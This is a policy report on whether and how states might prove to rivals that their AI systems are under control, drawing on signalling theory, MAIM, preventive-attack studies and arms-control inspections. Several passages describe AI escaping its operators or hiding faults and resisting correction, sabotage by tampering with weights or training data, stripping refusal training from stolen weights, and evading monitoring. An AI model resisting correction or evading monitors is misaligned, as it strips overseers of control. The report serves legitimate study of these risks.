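# State incentives to demonstrate the controllability of their own AI systems

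## What does it mean for a state to show that its AI is under control?

States generally keep quiet about what their most advanced technology can do, but a government may still want rivals to know that its people can control its most powerful AI systems. A rival that fears an accident or an escape may try to stop their development. Reassurance, meaning words or actions that convince a rival it is safer than it fears, could make that less likely. The subject lies between international relations, which studies how hostile states persuade one another, and AI safety, which studies whether people can control such systems.

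Suppose that a government is developing an AI system far more capable than anything its rival has. Its counter-intelligence service reports that the rival has discovered the project, perhaps from chip purchases and a new data centre's electricity use. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, major powers already track each other's AI development closely, because they could lose their standing as powers if a rival pulled ahead. In this case, the rival knows only that the project is large. The government wants to prevent a hostile reaction, which could range from sabotage to a military strike, and must decide what to tell the rival.

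### Capability, control and intent

A government could make claims about what its AI system can do, whether the operators control it, or how the government plans to use it. A rival could interpret "our AI is safe" as any of these claims, and conflating them causes much confusion.

Governments have the most reason to hide what their AI systems can do. A rival could learn from a detailed account how far behind it is, which of its networks and weapons are exposed, and perhaps how to build something similar. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists the wish to keep such know-how from adversaries among the obstacles to verifying anything about American AI. Governments do boast about capability in general terms. In April 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, hailed Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities, as a step that would keep America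 ahead of China. Bessent put the American lead at three to six months, the Miami Herald reported. A boast like that reveals roughly where a country ranks but almost nothing about how the system works.

A state's rivals also have a stake in whether it controls its AI. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it, and the harm could spread beyond one country's borders. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that if a state gave AI systems broad licence to design their own successors with minimal human oversight, even its allies would have good reason for grave concern, since a loss of control would threaten them as well. A government that can allay this fear benefits, apparently without giving up any advantage.

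In practice, showing control is harder to separate from showing strength. Control over a weak system would not impress a rival, so a government that wants to show control over a strong one may have to reveal some of what it can do. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials said in July 2026 that talks on AI safety offer Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The officials were arguing for talks, but the same prospect could lead a Chinese official to say very little in them.

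Intent concerns what the government will order the system to do. A rival may accept that the operators control the system and still fear it, because a system that reliably obeys will also obey a hostile order. This is domination fear, and evidence of control does not relieve it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) treats control and intent as separate questions. In discussing how a state could guarantee that its AI will not threaten others' security, it assumes that the state already takes verifiable measures against loss of control, then considers what else the state must prove. There is a great deal left to prove. For instance, a nuclear-armed rival would want to know that the state is not using AI to develop a missile defence good enough to cancel the rival's deterrent, and in the long run checking that could mean monitoring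 a whole country's research.

Control and intent also require different kinds of evidence. Tests can provide evidence about control because it concerns a system and an organisation at a given time. Intent concerns choices that a government has not yet made, possibly under leaders who have not yet taken office. Patell and Guest, who write about intent, stress that a state's conduct today may be a poor guide to its conduct once AI has given it overwhelming power. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because a state cannot bind itself to keep a promise once it has become stronger.

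The two assurances can conflict, because a design that gives a rival less reason to fear the government can give it more reason to fear the AI itself. For example, a state could prove its peaceful intent by building AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries, whoever gives the order, and that pass this refusal on to every successor. Patell and Guest point out that this would probably mean suppressing the operators' ability to change the system's goals, an ability that researchers often regard as a prerequisite for avoiding accidents with powerful AI.

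### What a claim of control asserts

Controllability is the ability of authorised people to direct, correct and stop an AI system, even when it is very capable. The last condition is important because control over a system that can do little is easy to achieve and demonstrate. In practice, controllability also requires securing the system against theft. A government could truthfully claim to meet one of these requirements while failing to meet another.

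A government that says operators can direct an AI system is claiming that the system carries out the tasks they set, within the limits they set, even in situations nobody has tested. No government could honestly make so broad a claim with present methods. Patell and Guest describe getting systems to reliably refuse forbidden requests as an unsolved technical problem, and there are many examples of users getting AI systems to do what their developers meant to prevent. A government could make the more modest claim that a particular system has followed its instructions on specified networks and with specified permissions.

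Correction is needed when direction fails. A state that claims it can correct its AI system is claiming that operators who find a fault in the system's behaviour or goals can fix it, and that the system will neither hide the fault nor resist the change. The claim also has to cover later systems. AI systems already help to develop their successors, so a government that vouches for this year's version needs some grounds for vouching for the next.

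The simplest part of control is the ability to stop the system, which means that authorised people can halt every running copy soon enough to prevent serious harm. To do this, they need to know where all the copies are. A government might have this ability and still direct the system badly. A rival that mainly worries about an accident may care more about whether the government can stop the system than about how well the government directs it.

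The word "authorised" implies security against theft. A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Patell and Guest note that a thief can also cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. To claim that a model is secure is to claim that neither an outsider nor a disloyal insider can take its weights. If that claim is false, anything the operators can prove about their ability to direct, correct and stop the system applies only to their own copy.

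It also matters which systems the claim covers. Patell and Guest, drawing on earlier work on verification, say an adversary would have to believe both that the highly capable American AI systems it knows of lack the ability or the inclination to be used against it, and that no others exist. They are writing about domination, but a claim of control has the same two parts. The government in the opening case could demonstrate faultless control of the project its rival found, and the rival could still wonder whether there was another. To settle that doubt, the government might have to let others track large amounts of computing power inside its territory, which is far more intrusive than demonstrating an off switch.

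Even if a state fully proved that its AI was under control, a rival could still worry about how the state might use it. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, uses the wider term "benignness" for AI systems and organisations that pose no significant danger to third parties. To judge an organisation benign, outsiders would need high confidence that it will not cause or enable a catastrophe through accident or lax security, that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate, and that it has no plans to harm others and would show visible signs in good time if its plans changed. Controllability mainly concerns the first of these conditions. Brundage avoided the word "safety" because people in AI often use it for that condition alone.

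### When the state speaks for a company

Private companies build most of these systems, so the authorised people who could stop one are mostly company staff, but governments still conduct the talks about them. American and Chinese delegations discussed guardrails for the most powerful models at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). After the two presidents met again in September, the Chinese government's account of the meeting said that "AI must be kept under human control" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). That statement does not distinguish between the state's own AI and anyone else's.

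A government has some standing to claim that its country's AI is under control, since it can regulate the firms on its territory and is often their customer. Patell and Guest give three reasons for treating the US government as the relevant actor even though companies lead AI development. First, it can buy strategic capabilities from independent firms, and it has already made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for national security work. Second, the government and companies may develop closer ties in future. Third, adversaries may believe the government and companies have close ties even if they have few.

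Xiao's 2025 dissertation at Columbia University provides evidence for that last reason. It studied how China's military reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman program for the board game Go. Xiao collected more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and used the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened without an event by combining comparison cases that the event did not affect. Publications on military AI rose significantly after AlphaGo's release in 2016, and the texts treated DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American AI power, even though the program played a board game and was built in London by a company that Google had bought two years earlier. Xiao's evidence covers how one country's military interpreted capability. It is a further step, though a natural one, to conclude that the same analysts would attribute a company's safety record to the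 American state.

Americans view Chinese firms in much the same way. According to *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment of the dangers of China's advanced AI, the Chinese Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". Asia Times reported that the US Defense Department has put Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD on its list of companies that support China's military. The suspicion has a basis in policy. Under a strategy of "military-civil fusion", Beijing encourages its armed forces and state-owned arms makers to work closely with civilian firms, according to researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The idea of a single chain of command is still too simple, because Chinese authorities often steer AI firms through minority stakes, financial support and purchasing. But a government that wants to reassure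 a rival has to start from what the rival believes, whether or not it is accurate.

When a state says that its AI is under control, it is usually asserting both that a company's staff can control the system and that the state can make the company use that control. A rival may doubt either claim. The company may also undercut the message. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, warns that firms' motives can diverge from those of the state where they have their headquarters. It finds that compatible messages from officials and company leaders can make a commitment more credible, and that contradictory ones can muddle it. Bessent's praise for Mythos is an example, because Anthropic had clashed with Washington over the company's role in military work. An analyst in Beijing could have taken the episode as a sign that the American state counts the company's AI as its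 own, or that it does not fully command the company.

### The vocabulary of signalling

Economists and political scientists have terms for situations in which one party knows something and wants another to believe it. The government and rival from the opening case can illustrate these terms.

Private information is what one side knows and the other cannot observe, such as the results of a government's shutdown drills, which its rival has not seen. The sender's type is the private fact that the receiver wants to learn. In Patell and Guest's paper, the type is how far a state would want to exploit an overwhelming advantage. Here it is whether the state controls its AI, so a government whose drills succeed is a different type from one whose drills fail.

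Cheap talk is a statement that nobody can check and that the speaker gives up nothing to make. A foreign minister's phone call assuring a rival government that his country's AI is under control is cheap talk, because a government that had lost control could make the same call. Patell and Guest treat private diplomatic assurances as the standard example, though they allow that such statements carry a little information, especially when officials repeat them consistently over a long period.

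Verifiable disclosure means releasing evidence that the receiver can check, so the sender can withhold it but not fake it. For example, a government might invite a rival's engineers to choose when a shutdown drill happens and watch the machines turn off.

A costly signal is an action that is informative because a sender who lacked the claimed quality would be less willing to bear its cost. For example, the government might deposit a large sum with a neutral country and agree to forfeit it if its AI system ever escapes, which would be a much less attractive deal to a government that expects an escape. Imbrie and colleagues define costly signals by what the sender loses if it backs down or fails to make good on a promise or threat. But a rival learns nothing from even a large cost if governments with and without control of their AI would accept it equally readily.

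If only governments with working controls make the deposit, the types separate, and the rival can tell them apart by who has paid. The types pool if every government makes the reassuring telephone call, because the rival then learns nothing from the call.

The usual signalling models assume that the sender knows its own type and that the type stays fixed. Patell and Guest show that assurances about intent can fail when the type may change, as it does when new leaders take office. Assurances about control face a more basic problem, because the government may not know its own type, which here means whether its AI is under control. It may have run its drills honestly, seen them succeed and believe everything it tells its rival, while the system has a fault that no drill exposed. Even a rival convinced of the government's honesty would therefore still have to judge its competence.

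## Would proof of control make a rival less likely to attack?

Suppose that the government from the opening case convinces its rival that the operators can direct, correct and stop the AI system. The rival may still be planning a preventive attack, meaning sabotage, a cyberattack or military force to stop a threat that it expects to grow. Whether the evidence changes its plans depends on which fear motivated them. Proof of control addresses loss-of-control fear, the worry that the system will escape its operators and cause harm across borders. It does not relieve domination fear, the worry that an obedient system will follow hostile orders, and could make that fear worse.

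### A threat to rivals either way

The most widely discussed account of why a state might attack another's AI project involves both fears. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers a state racing to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. The AI would endanger rivals' survival if the state lost control of it, and the state itself would endanger them if it kept control, because it could use the AI to invent and field weapons faster than anyone else could respond. A rival therefore has reason to disable the project before learning which will happen.

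*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that this reasoning will produce a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each Cold War superpower held back because the other could always strike back. But a nuclear power retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state sabotages a rival's AI project as soon as the project looks threatening. The expectation of sabotage is supposed to discourage each government from making a bid for dominance.

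*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of increasingly aggressive methods that a state could use against a rival's AI project. Intelligence agencies would begin by spying on the project. They could then move to covert sabotage. Planted or extorted insiders could tamper with a model's weights, its training data or the factories that make its chips, while hackers subtly degraded the training so that the finished system performed worse than its makers expected. The paper cites as a precedent Stuxnet, the computer worm that secretly damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment machines. Higher up the ladder are physical attacks on data centres and threats against assets unrelated to AI. Defence would be difficult. According to the paper, nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and burying one would raise a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars.

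On these premises, proof of control removes one reason for sabotage but not the other. Hendrycks and Khoja, who answered the proposal's critics in AI Frontiers, doubt that assurances could remove the second. They write that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

A state might ease both fears, that it will have an accident and that it will leap ahead, by showing that people still direct each step of its AI research. The proposal would tie the threat of sabotage to "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja regard recursion as the most plausible path to AI dominance and also as a plausible path to losing control, and they say that disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were doing this work. Evidence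 that a finished system obeys its operators might ease only the fear of an accident, because a government seeking dominance would also want an obedient system.

Racing makes both fears worse. The United States might race because it assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that these same assumptions imply a higher risk of great-power war and of losing control of the AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that a race could weaken safety practices and the rules that govern them. A state that cut corners to stay ahead would have less evidence of control to offer when its rivals had most reason to ask for it.

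### How likely is a preventive attack?

The value of proof of control in preventing an attack depends partly on how likely an attack would be without it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which states might go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The research organisation RAND published a later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which kept that conclusion.

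Clark (2025) quotes the framework's four variables in full in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research. They are the kind of shift in power a state expects, how well the available forms of attack would work, what those attacks would cost, and how inevitable the state considers conflict with its rival. The last includes the prospect that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger. Pressure to attack is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state to build it to keep its lead. None of the four variables concerns whether the developer can control its AI. The framework is about fear of domination, so a low estimate of the risk of attack based on it is weak evidence of how a state would react to a rival's project that seemed about to escape control.

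Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. On this finding, the leading state is the more likely attacker and the state catching up is the more likely target, so the state catching up has more need to reassure the leader. Proof that it can control its AI would help if the leader feared a hasty, careless imitation of its own project. It would not help if the leader objected to losing its monopoly, because a well-controlled competitor is more certain to end that monopoly than a badly controlled one.

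Other sceptics doubt that a preventive attack would work. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Both would also lack intelligence good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would offer absolute dominance. In this account, neither side seems to be considering a preventive attack so far. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

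Mazarr worries more that MAIM could create the danger it is meant to contain. If each state threatened to attack over ambiguous signs of progress, each would become almost paranoid about the other, and a misreading could start a war. Mazarr would prefer that both governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and invest in withstanding any harm AI causes.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They say that spies and military hackers already have the job of breaking into rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it, and need little excuse to do so. They also think the most advanced AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage now, because security at most AI companies is lax and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. They disagree with Burdette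 and Demelash about who would attack, and suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

Distinguishing war from sabotage narrows much of this disagreement. Burdette and Demelash estimate the probability of war, and Mazarr's doubts about credibility apply mainly to large strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja consider a range of actions that starts with espionage and covert tampering. War over AI could be very unlikely even if quiet sabotage is quite likely. All of these judgements rest on scenarios and analogies with other technologies, because there is no record of wars over AI from which to calculate a rate.

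A rival could also attack because it has misjudged a state's progress in AI. Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. Counting chips and data centres can also mislead in the other direction, because a better algorithm can produce a leap that satellites cannot detect. Arnold warns of a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack if it believes a breakthrough is close, and so decides to attack first. Proof of control would do little to correct a mistake about how far a project has got. An announcement that a very powerful system was under control might even reinforce the analysts' error.

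### Would nuclear weapons still protect a rival?

Domination fear is strongest if a controlled superintelligence would let its owner defeat a nuclear-armed state. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues against that possibility in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). AI could overturn nuclear deterrence only by enabling either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

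A successful first strike would require finding and destroying submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so even a superintelligent adviser could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The target could also use decoys to make the strike harder. Fearon thinks a nearly perfect missile shield would be even harder to achieve and would push rivals towards other ways of delivering a bomb, such as smuggling small devices into the country in advance. North Korea has a tiny economy compared with the United States or China, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. Fearon concludes that decisive new weapons or a shift in the balance of power are not likely enough to justify intensive arms racing or pre-emptive attacks.

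Fearon does not claim a considered view on the danger of AI systems acting on their own against global security. The argument therefore reduces the fear of being dominated but not the fear that a state will lose control of its AI. A nuclear-armed rival that accepted the argument would have less reason to attack, and a larger share of its remaining reason would be fear of accidents, which proof of control can address.

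The protection covers only states with nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike, and Fearon accepts that improvements in targeting could lead nuclear states to take costly and dangerous countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues note that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis. The reassuring analysis also can't restrain policymakers unless they believe it. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to find easy victories in war, and that preventive conflict should therefore be unlikely "to the extent that policymakers share these conclusions".

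### Mueller's three strategies

Karl Mueller of RAND focuses on leaders' beliefs in a chapter of the same volume. He argues that AI would cause a preventive attack only if it gave leaders a motive and deterrence failed. Both depend on what leaders expect, which may have little to do with how close anyone is to AGI. A government that believed its rival was a year from invincibility might attack even if the rival's project was making no progress.

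Those beliefs can differ between countries. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, expects China to follow American AI development closely enough that its fears will roughly match the real danger. But it adds that influential people in China are more likely than influential Americans to doubt that today's language models will scale to superintelligence. A sceptical rival would see less to fear from an American project and so have less interest in proof that it was under control.

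Mueller sorts the ways to avert a preventive attack into three strategies. The first, "protect and preempt", aims to make an attack look unlikely to succeed. A state can hide, harden, defend or disperse its facilities, and it can also try to destroy the rival's means of attack first. Most of the cost comes at the start, and an attacker can look for weak points the defender has missed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop the defensive side of this idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever reaches AGI first.

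The second strategy, "threaten and respond", relies on the threat of retaliation. It works best against large, open attacks, because nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously. It works less well against corrupting a training run or bribing an engineer, because the victim may not know whom to punish, or even that anything has happened.

Under the third strategy, "reassure and reward", a state tries to make peace more attractive than attack. Mueller points to Japan in 1941, which launched a disastrous war because its prospects without one looked desperate. Governments could share technology, make their AI work more transparent, or leave their AI infrastructure vulnerable so that rivals knew they could punish bad behaviour. Mueller expects reputations to change slowly and warns that rivals will give more weight to actions than to words. Proof of control belongs to this strategy, but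 it cannot settle the suspicions Mueller mentions, which are about imperial ambitions.

The strategies can conflict. A state cannot maximise protection for its data centres and also leave them exposed as a guarantee of its good behaviour. Openness about technology may calm a rival, but it also tends to improve the rival's ability to attack. Mueller recommends three measures that avoid these trade-offs: better methods for tracing covert attacks, talks between the United States and China on shared risks, and less boasting by whichever side is ahead. Governments would find it hard to reduce the boasting, because AI companies attract investment by making large claims and get more attention than governments do.

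### A model of the two fears

A small model can show when evidence of control calms a rival. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and it treats the rival as a cool calculator. The rival attacks if

s[uL + (1 − u)dD] > C

where

- u is the chance, in the rival's estimation, that the developer loses control of its AI;
- L is the harm that the rival would then suffer;
- d is the chance that the developer uses the AI against the rival if it keeps control;
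- D is the harm from that hostile use;
- s is the chance that an attack on the project works;
- C is the cost of attacking, including any retaliation.

The expression in square brackets is the total harm the rival expects if it leaves the project alone. Multiplying it by s gives the harm the rival expects an attack to prevent, which is its gain from attacking. The rival attacks when that gain exceeds the cost.

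Evidence of control lowers u. This reduces the expected harm from an escape, uL, but it raises the expected harm from hostile use, (1 − u)dD, because a developer can use an AI system against others only if it still controls it. Rearranging the left-hand side makes the net effect visible:

s[dD + u(L − dD)]

A lower u reduces the gain from attacking only if L is greater than dD. Evidence of control therefore weakens a rival's incentive to attack only if the rival expects to suffer more from an escaped AI than from a controlled one, given that the developer might never use the controlled AI against it.

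Two invented rivals show the difference. In each case the developer produces convincing evidence that lowers u from 0.3 to 0.05.

| | Rival that mainly fears an accident | Rival that mainly fears domination |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from loss of control, L | 100 | 60 |
| Harm from hostile use, D | 80 | 80 |
| Chance of hostile use, d | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Expected harm from a controlled AI, dD | 24 | 72 |
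| Chance that an attack works, s | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost of attacking, C | 20 | 35 |
| Gain from attacking before the evidence | 23.4 (attacks) | 34.2 (holds back) |
| Gain from attacking after the evidence | 13.9 (holds back) | 35.7 (attacks) |

For the first rival, the expected harm before the evidence is 0.3 × 100 from an escape plus 0.7 × 24 from hostile use, or 46.8. The gain from attacking is half of that, 23.4, which exceeds the cost of 20, so the rival attacks. After the evidence, the expected harm falls to 27.8 and the gain to 13.9, so it does not attack. The same evidence raises the second rival's expected harm from 68.4 to 71.4, because that rival had been partly relying on the project to fail. Its gain from attacking rises from 34.2 to 35.7, which exceeds its cost of 35, so it now attacks.

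The evidence lowers the first rival's gain from attacking by 9.5 but raises the second's by only 1.5. It therefore averts the first rival's attack if the cost of attacking is between 13.9 and 23.4, but provokes the second only if that cost is between 34.2 and 35.7. On these numbers, a developer has more reason to expect proof of control to fail to deter a rival like the second than to provoke it. The evidence would greatly increase a rival's gain from attacking only if the rival expected an escaped AI to do it very little harm, perhaps because it thought the developer would suffer most of the damage.

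The evidence also cannot provoke a rival that considers loss of control at least as harmful to itself as hostile use. Because d is a probability, dD cannot exceed D, so for such a rival L is at least as large as dD, however hostile it believes the developer to be. People who think an escaped superintelligence could kill everyone therefore have good reason to expect that proof of control would not provoke an attack, provided the rival's leaders share their view. If those leaders regard escape as science fiction, their L is small, and the proof will either have no effect or make an attack more likely.

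Even with perfect proof, when u is zero, the gain from attacking is still sdD, which is 12 for the first rival and 36 for the second. The second rival would therefore attack at a cost of 35 even if it were certain that nothing would escape. The first would not launch a military strike costing 20, but it might still try low-cost sabotage. Suppose that a covert operation costs it 1 and has a one-in-ten chance of working. The gain is 4.7 before the evidence, 2.8 after it and 2.4 with perfect proof, so the operation looks worthwhile in all three cases. Mueller makes the same point about deterrence in general, that when an attack costs little, even a minuscule chance of success gives little reason to refrain. Proof of control is thus better suited to preventing air strikes than to preventing tampering.

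Three of Burdette and Demelash's four variables match terms in the inequality fairly closely. The effectiveness of an attack is s, its cost is C, and the perceived inevitability of conflict resembles d. The fourth, the expected shift in power, largely determines D. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons also concerns D. If the second rival accepted it and cut D from 80 to 40, the gain from attacking would drop to 21.6, well below the cost of 35, and evidence of control would then reduce it to 18.6. Proof of control therefore works better on a rival that feels secure against domination.

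### Why perfect proof leaves a commitment problem

The remaining danger, dD, depends on what the developer will choose to do later. The political scientist Robert Powell explained in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) why this can lead to war even if neither side is mistaken about anything. If power is about to shift quickly and by a large amount, the declining state knows that the rising state will be able to demand far more in future. The rising state may offer generous terms today and sincerely mean to honour them, but nothing will hold it to them once it is strong. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

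In another invented example, two states divide something worth 100 in each of two periods. If the declining state fights now, it has a 70 per cent chance of taking everything in both periods, but it would lose 20 from the war itself, win or lose, so fighting is worth 120. If it waits, the rising state can hand over at most the full 100 in the first period. By the second period, the declining state would have only a 10 per cent chance of winning a war, so fighting would be worth less than nothing and the rising state would have no reason to concede anything. Waiting is therefore worth at most 100, and the declining state attacks.

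War is wasteful for both states. If the rising state could bind itself to pay 30 in the second period, the declining state would accept 130 in total and the rising state would keep 70, which is more than the 40 it could expect from a war that also cost it 20. But the rising state will not want to pay when the second period comes, and both states know this. The problem arises from the size and speed of the shift in power. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 50 per cent, it could still threaten a war worth 30, and the rising state would have to pay.

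In this example, each state already knows everything about the other's strength, costs and aims, so better evidence would reveal nothing new. For the same reason, proof of control cannot solve the problem when the rising state's strength comes from AI. The proof can show that the operators will be able to stop the system, but a rival that fears domination wants to know whether a future government will choose not to use the system against the rival.

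Any solution has to change the shift in power or the rising state's freedom to exploit it. If Mazarr is right that AI will advance gradually and unevenly, the shift may be slow enough for each year's bargain to hold. Mueller suggests that a state leave its infrastructure vulnerable so that the rival can still punish it later, but adds that this reassures the rival only if it believes it could inflict severe enough punishment. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI itself might enable countries to make binding commitments, and Patell and Guest propose ways for a state to make its promises of restraint more credible. In the two-fears model, such measures lower d or D. They also become more valuable as control improves, because a fall in d reduces the gain from attacking by more when the rival is confident that the developer will keep control. If the second rival accepted the evidence of control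 and d also fell from 0.9 to 0.3, its gain from attacking would drop from 35.7 to 12.9.

### What the model leaves out

The rival in the model can only attack or do nothing. A real government could also speed up its own programme, steal the technology, negotiate, or wait for better information. Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies do the pioneering work and then putting the results to better use, which would make attacking them counterproductive. Bargaining may also be easier than the model implies, because an escaped AI would harm the developer as well as the rival. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the contest between the United States and China as a series of games and finds that shared dangers such as misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend)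 could create conditions for cooperation.

In the model, an attack either removes the whole danger or changes nothing. In practice, it might only delay the project, and a failed attack could turn a peaceful developer hostile. Sabotage might also cause the accident that the attacker feared. A saboteur who tampers with an AI system's weights or training data to make it less capable could easily make it less controllable too.

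The model also assumes that evidence changes only u. But the inspections or demonstrations that prove control may also show the rival where the computers are and how to damage them, which would raise s, its chance of a successful attack. If s rose from 0.5 to 0.75 for the first rival, its gain after the evidence would be 20.9 instead of 13.9, and it would still attack.

Better control may also make hostile use easier, which would raise d. A government will hesitate to use an AI system in a cyberattack or a war if it fears that the system will fail or turn on its own side, and precise control removes that fear. For the first rival, the evidence of control no longer averts the attack if it also raises d from 0.3 to above about 0.46. There is some reason to think that real governments might respond this way. One reason Mueller gives for why Beijing might not attack American AI projects is that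 Chinese leaders may doubt Washington's ability to control and wield an AGI built by a private American company. A convincing American demonstration of control would remove that doubt and give Beijing less reason for restraint.

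## Why might a state keep quiet or appear less in control than it is?

A government may decide to say nothing even if its AI is firmly under control and its rival mainly fears an accident. Evidence of control may help the rival's spies and saboteurs, and in some negotiations looking slightly dangerous may be an advantage. The government must also consider whether the rival would hold back after seeing good evidence, and how much an honest account of its tests would hurt it at home.

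### What evidence of control gives away

States faced this problem in arms control long before AI. Hostile states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so could save them a great deal of money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Inspections could remove that fear, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse them because inspectors learn more than whether anyone is cheating. A visit to confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base.

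In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret while another watches it and can respond by going to war or by arming itself. An agreement between them has to be transparent enough that cheating would not be worthwhile. It also has to be secure, so the watching state must not learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Transparency therefore sets a minimum for the chance that monitoring detects cheating, and security sets a maximum. Suppose the watching state needs a 60 per cent chance of detection. The two can reach an agreement if the other state can safely tolerate inspections that provide up to 75 per cent, but not if it can tolerate only 40 per cent, even though both would be better off with an agreement.

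This trade-off between transparency and security disappears if spies and satellites alone can provide the minimum transparency needed. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in plain view. But they failed to limit air forces, because a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and only intrusive inspections could have shown which it was making. Britain opposed such inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty did not want foreigners to see the "bareness of the cupboard".

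Well-designed inspections can ease the trade-off between proving compliance and protecting secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept the same inspections of its own sites. The negotiators later settled on narrower access. The Americans devised a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. Once both governments judged the risk to their secrets mild, they agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles.

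Advanced AI has most of the features that Coe and Vaynman associate with a severe trade-off. They expect trouble where a capability is small, quick to produce at many sites, hard to distinguish from civilian technology, or housed alongside other secrets. AI weights are easy to copy, and one data centre may serve both a bank and an intelligence agency. A report on tests of such a system would contain much that a rival could use for other purposes:

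| Part of the test report | What it shows about control | What else a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks in the tests | Whether the operators tested the system on anything difficult | What the system can do |
| Attempts to make the system disobey | How often it broke its limits | Which tricks work, for use on a stolen copy or by a bribed insider |
| The design of the monitoring | How operators would notice misbehaviour | What a saboteur has to avoid or disable |
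| Shutdown drills | How quickly operators can stop every copy | Where the copies run and how an outsider might stop them |

A government could remove the sensitive details, but those are often the details that would persuade an expert. It could instead let a neutral body see everything and publish only a verdict. Coe and Vaynman say this would avoid the trade-off in principle, provided both sides trust the body to be impartial and to keep out spies. The United States reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq, so a government has some reason to doubt that a neutral body would keep spies out.

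Governments sometimes reveal military secrets on purpose. *Conceal or Reveal?*, by Green and Long, studies capabilities that lose their value once an enemy understands them. It finds that a state is more likely to reveal such a capability if the state could replace it and if the adversary would struggle to develop countermeasures. Green and Long's earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), gives examples of both secrecy and disclosure. In the 1960s, the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept quiet about it. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Americans needed years to recover some of the lost ability. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The interception method was nothing special, and the Soviet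 air-defence forces were likely to resist a costly overhaul of their communications.

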